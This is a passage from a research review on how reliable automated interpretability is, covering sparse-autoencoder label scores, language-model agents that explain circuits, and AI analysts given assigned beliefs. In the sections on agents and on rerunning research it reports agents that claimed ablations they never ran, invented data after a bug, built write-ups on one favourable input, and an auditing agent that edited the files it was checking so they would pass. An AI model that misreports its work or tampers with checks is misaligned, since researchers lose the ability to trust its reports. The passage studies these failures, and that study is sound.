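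The fuzzing scores for trained and random versions were often close. In the largest model, they overlapped across layers, with each score based on 100 features. The gap was wider in smaller models. As a control, the team replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the labels then scored near chance.

The control helps explain the result because even a random network turns the same word into a similar list of numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "papers" in all three of its listed examples, and another on "trainers". The first feature's label named the word correctly, while the second's added unrelated items such as units of measurement. Both features follow real patterns that come from the text rather than from training. Trained models also had features that responded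 to many different words, especially in later layers, but the average label score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score is insufficient evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In their closest comparison, each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.88 for detection, against 0.90 with normal training. This restriction still leaves plenty of room to learn, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. The encoder was also free to learn. When they froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that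 scored above 0.7.

Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss. They built data from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and TopK recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding most of the true features, even with the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

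Checking whether features recur across training seeds can reveal problems that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although labels could still score highly for detection.

### The same feature, scored twice

Label scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment while changing one part of the labelling pipeline at a time. They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*:

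$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is how much features differ from one another, and the second term in the denominator is how much one feature's score moves between conditions. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores, and one near 0 means that the differences between them are noise. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

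| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some of the difference in scores in the first row may be real, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't apply to the second row. Under simulation, detection and a fourth rule called purity, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, which with 250 features is an average of 0.4 features in common.

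Averaging about 14 independent draws would raise the ICC for detection from 0.18 to 0.75, by the usual formula for repeated measurements. Averaging would not help simulation, where the features showed no consistent differences.

The fragility of fuzzing undermines claims about individual features. It doesn't undermine Heap and colleagues' comparison, which also held for detection, because average scores over many features were much steadier. The draw also matters when comparing types of autoencoder, since it explained 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the type explained less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model throughout, so they may have missed variation between scoring models.

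The choice of examples can also shift every score in the same direction. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports better labels when the labelling model received examples of varied strength instead of only the strongest. The number of examples mattered less: the average detection score was 0.71 with ten examples and 0.74 with forty.

### Concepts nobody was looking for

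Supporters of sparse autoencoders think the main advantage is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Someone who writes prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) already has the concept of an indirect object in mind, whereas an autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend this use in their title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

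*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that looked for features linked to an outcome. A feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted more engagement with news, and one for food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings. Both ideas are ordinary, but the researchers didn't have to propose them first. The search covers thousands of patterns that nobody would have had time to test by hand.

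Naming the features brings familiar concepts back in. A label is usually a phrase of 10 to 20 tokens, which the labelling model builds from words that people already use. Heap and colleagues list a feature from a randomised model with three examples, all active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The examples share a fragment of spelling, but the label describes nouns for people or things with authority over something.

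Machine-written labels can also be wrong for features in trained models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. One feature had a label about web development but responded to the programming language Dart, so text written to fit the label didn't activate it at all. Another was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Even an accurate label can be vague. Over 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

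A pattern with no short English name tends to get a poor label and a low score, and researchers may then filter it out. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for instance, scores features sampled from a pool that has already passed two filters for interpretability. GPT-4o then sorts these features by type of trigger according to a written rubric. Each step is sensible, but together they select for features that fit categories people already had, and the whole field can share this preference without noticing.

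Directional bias can enter when someone picks which features to show. A researcher who hopes to find a feature for deception can search thousands of labels for that word and show the best match. None of these studies measured how often that happens, but there is ample opportunity because a dictionary contains so many candidates, and the ones that look best can change when new examples are drawn.

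Some newer tools test labels more thoroughly. *DECODE* (2026) gives each feature three independently generated labels, each with three scores, and shows users where the labels differ. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations and revises them after testing each on the autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present their features as one valid decomposition among several. Testing a label against new text can expose the mistake about Dart. Agreement between labelling models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may produce the same familiar word.

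## Language-model agents that analyse circuits

With ACDC and its successors, a person still has to work out what each component does. An *interpretability agent* can take over that step too. It is a language model that runs experiments on another model and writes up what it finds. Unlike most of the models that label sparse-autoencoder features, it chooses each experiment itself.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They tested it on six circuits that people had already found and explained: IOI in two models, Greater-Than, acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and remembering which object is in which box. They gave the agent each circuit's components and asked it for the explanation.

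### One component at a time

The agent starts with a single component, such as head 9 in layer 9, and 20 prompts for the task. It can look up which tokens a head attends to and patch in activations from another prompt. It can also use the *logit lens*, which turns a component's output into scores for the next token, as if the later layers did nothing. In each round the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, with a reason for each. It can also write its own prompts. It stops when it submits a final hypothesis, on average after 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. A separate call to Claude then sorts the components into groups with similar functions.

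For head 9 in layer 9 on IOI, the agent noticed that the head attended strongly to the person who wasn't giving the gift. It then tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action and promotes that name, a specialisation it said "makes evolutionary sense". Researchers had called this head a *name mover* because it attends to the recipient's name and copies it to the output. The two accounts mostly agree, but the agent also decided that the head carries positional information rather than the name's identity, which is hard to reconcile with copying the name.

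Haklay and colleagues scored the explanations by asking GPT-5 to match each one to a published description from the same circuit. This is a multiple-choice test, with only two choices for Greater-Than. An explanation can contain serious mistakes and still pass if it is closer to the right description than to the others.

By this measure the agent did fairly well, though its explanations rarely matched the human ones perfectly. A much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, also did fairly well. The agent's 6,382 tool calls brought no consistent gain over this system. Haklay and colleagues think the score doesn't measure the agent's real advantage, which is that it can test and revise a hypothesis. The fixed results may also have been enough for such well-studied components, or both systems may have already memorised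 the answers.

### Instructions as a hidden setting

The agent picks its experiments, but its several pages of instructions contain many of the choices an analyst would otherwise make. They require patching experiments. They repeatedly tell the agent to separate positional from semantic information, and its conclusion about head 9 used that distinction. They also call for a "unified hypothesis" that covers most of the prompts, which discourages the agent from reporting that a head does two different jobs.

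According to one instruction, a patch that leaves the answer unchanged means either that the component has no influence on the answer or that both prompts gave it the same relevant information. The instruction omits the possibility that a backup head took over, although backups are common in the IOI circuit. An agent that follows this advice could dismiss every working head that has a backup.

### When the human answer is the doubtful one

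Some of the agent's apparent errors turned out to be problems with the published labels. For example, researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

That is too low for a label that sounds like a rule, but it doesn't show that the label was wrong. A head that attended at random to one of dozens of earlier tokens would rarely land on the previous one. The label also came from work on IOI sentences, where the head could behave more regularly than in general text.

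The box task gives stronger evidence. People had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in just 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in most examples. Patching gave less evidence against the labels, because replacing a head's output rarely raised the probability of the right object. Still, the heads behave too differently for their shared label to be a good standard for grading an agent, which could lose marks for describing them accurately.

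### Answers the model already knew

Replicating a published result is a common test of research agents, but it only works if the agent hasn't memorised the result. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. Claude named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and described their functions correctly, but wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. For example, it labelled two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads.

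This was not apparent from the agent's reports. Claude never said that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its explanations still contained errors. In one exception, the one-pass system described head 9 in layer 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

Claude didn't recognise the box task, yet from a single example it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. There are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box. A good match can therefore come from memory, a plausible guess or experiments, and a score that compares only the final explanations can't distinguish between them.

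To see how much the experiments mattered on IOI, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the results before the agent saw them. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{shown result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had simply been reciting the circuit from memory, shuffling the results wouldn't have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy may have held steady up to α = 0.7 because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it found the real pattern through the noise.

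An example shows why the noise explanation is plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the right name and 0.02 on some other token, and the shuffle exchanges the two values. At α = 0.7 the agent sees about 0.25 on the right name and 0.57 on the other token, so a single prompt would mislead it. But if every prompt has its own shuffle, the false peak falls on a different token each time, while the right name always gets about 0.25. An agent comparing ten prompts could work out that the head attends to the right name.

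Random noise is therefore a weak test of memory. Zhang and Li (2026) found a better one in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, which is to give agents evidence that clearly points to a different answer. Their Claude agents answered 83% of questions about biological data correctly without seeing the data. When the researchers reversed the evidence in ten tasks about genes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and hiding the genes' names raised that to 93%. An equivalent test for circuits would show an agent one head's results under another head's number, then repeat the test with the numbers hidden.

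### Swapping heads instead of asking people

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where a head looks (its query and key, or QK) separately from the weights that decide what it copies (its value and output, or OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

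$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that measures how far each swap moves the model's predictions. They averaged the results over 40 prompts, then gave each grouping of heads a *silhouette score*. For one head, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

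where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head resembles another group more than its own.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One pass, mean | One pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
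| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually less coherent than the published ones. They also varied a lot from run to run. On acronyms, the agent's average score was −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and its best run scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. A single run could have produced a better grouping than the experts' or a much worse one. This variation is arbitrary, and a researcher can reduce it by running the agent many times and keeping the most coherent result.

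On the task about objects with colours, even the published groups scored only 0.02, so either those groups aren't very distinct or swapping weights is a poor way to detect what they share. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the published ones on four of the five tasks, but not on IOI in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was 0.03.

A swap can't test whether an explanation is true. An agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them as punctuation detectors and still get a perfect score. But neither the agent nor the judge can raise this score by remembering a paper's wording, so the swap is useful alongside replication.

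### Circuits with no published answer

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to test agents on circuits that no paper has explained. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 of InterpBench's small transformers, whose mechanisms are known. It leaves out the two IOI models because an agent might remember the answer. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about its role and tests that hypothesis by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, with a maximum of three attempts in total.

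The study ran HyVE with four language models. It also tried three of them on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model:

| Model running HyVE | Right role category | Right description of the task | Code ran without error | Right roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
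| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | – |

The agents clearly learned something from their experiments, although the correct role is easier to guess than it looks, since always choosing the most common of the five categories would be right 44% of the time. Most failures came when an agent tried to check its hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but its code often crashed, while Claude's code usually ran but its tests were less likely to show whether the hypothesis was right.

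The choice of language model is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. Gemini described the small transformers' tasks best but got the roles of seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it treated a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a researcher who chose Gemini for its benchmark score would have published a very different account of that circuit than one who chose Claude.

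A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent tested anything. On 31 of the circuits, the study compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent free to choose its own method. Each described about 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

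Newer models also misread their own experiments. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, against 85.6 for features that people had selected. To find a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). On another task, however, the same model rejected a supposed cat feature after finding that it also responded to "Copycat" and "Catalytic".

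### Rerunning the research

If a good match with the published answer proves so little, the alternative is to check the work itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and fills in a checklist about whether the claims follow from the results. A fresh session of the model then tries to reproduce the findings without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two versions. MechEvalAgent also checks whether the finding holds for at least one new model or example.

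Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions, and human researchers had produced the other ten. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates the problem, because the checklist counts duplicated code and blocks that crash before the agent fixes them. MechEvalAgent also examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any of the three examinations found one. The human projects did only slightly better overall, passing 79% of the checks compared with about 75% for the agents' projects. The gap was larger in statistics, where 60% of the human projects gave adequate measures of uncertainty for their main results and none of the agents' projects did.

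Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the reviewers had missed. The three reviewers all co-wrote the paper, and only one examined each project, so someone else might dispute some of the 51. They include problems that are hard to spot without running the code. In one project, an agent had reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent's code had scored only the first 20 examples, and its report did not mention this.

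The agent clearly made an analyst's choice here without disclosing it. This isn't evidence of directional bias, because the full dataset gave the agent's circuit a better score.

Other cases look more like wishful reporting. An agent studying how a model recognises unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Tan's 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls agents "biased toward optimism". Goodfire's researchers have seen agents invent data when a bug blocked an experiment, and build a write-up around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. These are observations from daily work, not measured rates, but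 they describe a bias towards reporting success, whatever the hypothesis.

MechEvalAgent has a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. Stricter instructions and file permissions mostly stopped this. An auditor biased towards approval is still useful when it reports a failure, but a pass from it is weaker evidence that the project is sound.

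### Agreement without independence

A model trained on the interpretability literature tends to classify attention heads as name movers, previous-token heads or another published type. If one of those papers is wrong, an agent may repeat the error and support it with new experiments, which makes the error look independently confirmed.

Suppose the literature has left an agent favouring one explanation by 20 to 1, and its own experiments favour a rival by 5 to 1. It should still prefer the published explanation by 4 to 1, as a well-read person would. But counting the agent's conclusion as new evidence would be a mistake, because it would count the literature twice. Ten copies of the agent could all endorse the published explanation after finding evidence against it. Goodfire suggests treating agreement between several agents as replication. This is a reasonable way to catch random errors,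 but it doesn't catch errors caused by an expectation that all the agents share. MechEvalAgent's replications have the same limitation when they use the same model as the original research.

Nobody has yet shown an agent repeating a particular published error because it had read about it. The nearest case is an IOI project that Bai and colleagues examined. The agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding. However, their instructions for replication projects also stated the hypothesis to test, so the agent's expectation could have come from the prompt.

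There is also evidence that agents can depart from the literature. Haklay and colleagues found that the previous-token and value-fetcher labels were doubtful only because their systems' results disagreed with those labels. People then ran the larger tests that showed how poorly the labels fitted. An agent can be useful in this way even if it has expectations, provided that someone investigates the disagreements instead of marking them as errors.

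Agents also leave much better records than people do, because their logs show every experiment, including the ones that failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses such logs to identify five causes of failure, including poor judgement about which feedback to act on. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed over 25,000 runs of agents working mainly on chemistry and materials problems. The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the logs, and revised a belief after a test had refuted it in only 26%. They used a language model to classify the steps, so the exact rates depend partly on that model's judgement, but scores for the final answers would not have shown this behaviour at all.

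It is easier to find a missing experiment in an agent's logs than to tell that the agent remembered the answer. Anyone can search the code for an ablation that the report claims to include. But Claude could recite most of the IOI circuit and never mentioned recognising it, so a person who read the whole log would have seen only hypotheses, experiments and a conclusion. Reading is also slow. Bai and colleagues' reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, and an agent can produce projects much faster than that.

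## AI analysts given one dataset and opposing beliefs

Many-analyst projects with human researchers could only ask people what they already believed and look for a pattern in their results, because nobody can assign a belief to a person. With an AI agent, an experimenter can write the belief into the prompt and rerun the analysis with nothing else changed. Two teams did this in 2026. Two others ran agents with no assigned belief to see how much they disagreed. All four experiments concern ordinary data analysis, such as regressions on survey answers or stock trades, and none of the agents studied a neural network. They are still the most direct test of whether automating an analysis removes researcher bias.

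### The same prompt, ten times over

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six language models to analyse twelve years of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to merge the files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate each department's reappointment rate, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompting style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts. (Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words.)

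The estimated slopes varied in sign as well as size, and runs with identical settings could differ even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which seemed to come mostly from how the models prepared the data, such as how they ordered tied records and whether they kept records with no organisation name. Most runs found no significant relationship, so their conclusions differed less than their slopes. A person who analysed the same data also found no significant relationship.

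Nobody had given these models a reason to want a positive slope. Two agents with opposing beliefs would therefore sometimes disagree even if the beliefs had no effect, and an experiment has to separate the two sources. If θ is an agent's estimate and b is its assigned belief, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\theta \mid b)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid b]\big)$$

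The variance in the agents' results has two parts. One is arbitrary variation among agents that share a belief, and the other is directional bias, which comes from the distance between the groups' averages. Suppose two equally large groups average +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02 inside each. Arbitrary variation then contributes 0.0004 to the variance and directional bias contributes 0.0001, so belief accounts for a fifth of the total. A single run from each group could easily come out in the wrong order, but with 20 runs per group, the gap between the averages would be about three times its standard error.

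### 150 agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents about 7 billion rows of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Working alone, each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed from 2015 to 2024 and chose its own measures. The isolation mattered, because in trial runs without it agents found and copied one another's work. A hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the median estimate in per cent per year, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates), and the single choice that explained most of the variation:

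| Hypothesis | Median | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
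| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares traded for more money. "Trading volume" can mean either measure, much as "the IOI circuit" is ambiguous until someone chooses an ablation method.

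The range of 10.69 is the distance between those two groups, and it is that wide only because each group included more than a quarter of the agents. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 agents on OpenAI models, 34 of them counted shares and the range fell to 1.7. The question was no clearer than before, but nearly all the agents shared a preference, which a reader could easily mistake for a firm result. A researcher who picks the model therefore also picks the measure, in effect. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Claude Opus agent used the variance ratio.

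Gao and Xiao modelled their design on *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which studied 164 finance teams. The spread across the human teams was about as large as the standard error of a typical estimate. Across the agents, the spread was between 0.6 and 15 times the median standard error, and more than three times on four of the six hypotheses. This doesn't show that agents disagree more than people, because the human teams studied different data (European index futures) and the ratio also depends on how precise each estimate is.

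The agents explored less than the human teams in one respect. All 150 fitted a trend line by least squares, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. The instructions asked for an average change per year, and Gao and Xiao think this may have encouraged trend lines.

Peer review reduced the spread of estimates among the human teams, as Menkveld and colleagues report. Among the agents, written reviews from two other agents changed the spread by less than 11% on every hypothesis, although 42% of the agents changed a measure. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents measuring volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Estimates converged sharply within some groups of measures, but agents that switch in both directions are copying examples rather than working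 out which measure is better.

### Asking for a result

Bertran and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt favours one answer. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, five personas and three datasets: the soccer records, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but the estimates still varied widely. For the election surveys, the question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Estimates for that question ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed an audit.

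One persona was neutral, a sceptical one expected the hypothesis to be false, and a third expected it to be true. The other two were told to search through many specifications for the strongest defensible support. The more extreme of these was also told to maximise that support by any means and to keep the instruction out of its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with this persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the coding trial. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference.

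The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the full transcript of each run and passed 67% of them. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs from the three personas not instructed to search, and 53% and 57% from the two that were. The rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Sonnet was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. This could be because Sonnet was the best analyst, or because it was more likely to pass work that shared its habits.

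The agents' estimates varied much less when they had a detailed plan. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, their estimates clustered around that team's result, even though they could depart from the method where they saw reason to.

### Belief without an instruction to cheat

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. They gave each agent a one-paragraph statement of a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but never asked for a particular result. The agent then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and picked one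 of the hundred to report. They ran 20 agents for each belief on each question.

In all four domains, the agents' results followed their beliefs. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support for welfare per extra percentage point of immigrants differed by 2.0 percentage points. This was 72% of the 2.8-point difference among 42 human teams with a stated position. The gap in statistical significance was far larger among the agents, at 5.7 units of the z-statistic, than among the human teams, at 0.6.

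The 72% is a shaky comparison because the human figure comes from Borjas and Breznau's study, whose evidence of ideological bias is still disputed. That dispute doesn't affect the gap between the agents, since the experimenters assigned their beliefs. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.8 points remained, which must have come from the agents' choices because nothing in the shuffled data could justify it.

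Belief may have mattered so much more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study because these agents had to keep trying new models and then choose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents saw their results and tried again, and it widened further when they chose which model to report. Bertran and colleagues' agents could also revise their work, but they didn't have to fit a hundred models. Miao and colleagues' prompt also told the agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, so it emphasized the belief more than a single paragraph suggests.

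In two of the logs, for example, an agent opposed to immigration and an agent in favour of it each ran a simple regression and got essentially the same small negative slope. The first treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The second suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, so it controlled for them. This is a standard remedy, and across all the agents' analyses it made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely, so the second agent hadn't chosen a method it knew would favour its view. But it had a reason to keep looking where the first had a reason to stop, which is the situation Gelman and Loken write as T(y; φ(y)).

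The most important choice was how to measure immigration. Agents could use the *stock*, the share of residents born abroad, or the *flow*, the rate at which people arrive or leave, and either is easy to defend in a report. With other choices held constant, using stocks multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 0.11 and using flows multiplied them by 5.3. Agents in favour of immigration had 2.2 times the odds of using flows.

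An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between analysts given opposing beliefs. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the sample, about the rate expected by chance from two unrelated reviewers with those pass rates. Miao and colleagues prefer an agreement statistic that is less affected by high pass rates, and it indicates moderate agreement. The reviews show that most of the reports looked acceptable to experts, but they are weaker evidence that either the AI or the human reviewers could identify the unsound ones.

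### Reporting the whole range

Each run costs about $1.68, so a dishonest analyst can generate results until one suits, but a reader can also afford to check how unusual the published result is. The people who ran these experiments don't conclude that researchers should stop using agents, but Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to come with a multiverse analysis and the exact prompts.

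Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which measures how extreme a reported result t is among the defensible analyses of the same data:

$$m(t) = 2\min\big\{\Pr[T \le t],\; \Pr[T \ge t]\big\}$$

T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from that set. For the immigration question, the set contains all 4,392 specifications that passed review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral instructions. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so only about 66 of the agents' analyses were at least that negative.

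If the human analyses were random draws from the same set, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people used methods the agents seldom tried, since about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model the agents never used. Rebuilding the set with OpenAI's agents gave the same answer on 93% of the human results below 0.05. But those agents apparently worked from the same instructions, including the same list of seven kinds of choice, so this agreement doesn't rule out a gap in the list.

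Gao and Xiao prefer to list the choices once, because independent agents keep rediscovering the same ones. In their system, one agent lists the options for a published paper, and a second rejects the indefensible ones and picks the significance test before anyone sees an estimate. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks the code. They applied the system to ten papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of specifications that kept the published sign and significance ranged from zero to 78%, and the share that kept at least the sign was usually higher. In five papers, an explicit claim that a result was robust or a diagnostic satisfactory failed on the paper's own data. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

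The system leaves much of the judgement to the agent that decides which options are valid. When an OpenAI model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements concerned which significance test to use, not any estimate. In the fourth, the second model did not propose a control that the first had required in every specification, and the share of specifications supporting the published result rose from 10% to 46%. A larger project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), covers more than 300 papers but analysed each only once, with a single agent rating the options. It acknowledges that this design can't show how much another agent's ratings would differ.

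### Choices missing from the list

A multiverse analysis can vary only the choices that somebody has identified. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' choices in the soccer analyses into a fixed list of 21 slots, but a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* instead builds its list from the code. It divides each script into lines that make a decision and lines that don't, then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. If one competent analyst could use two options in the same script, it assigns them to separate forks instead of treating them as rivals.

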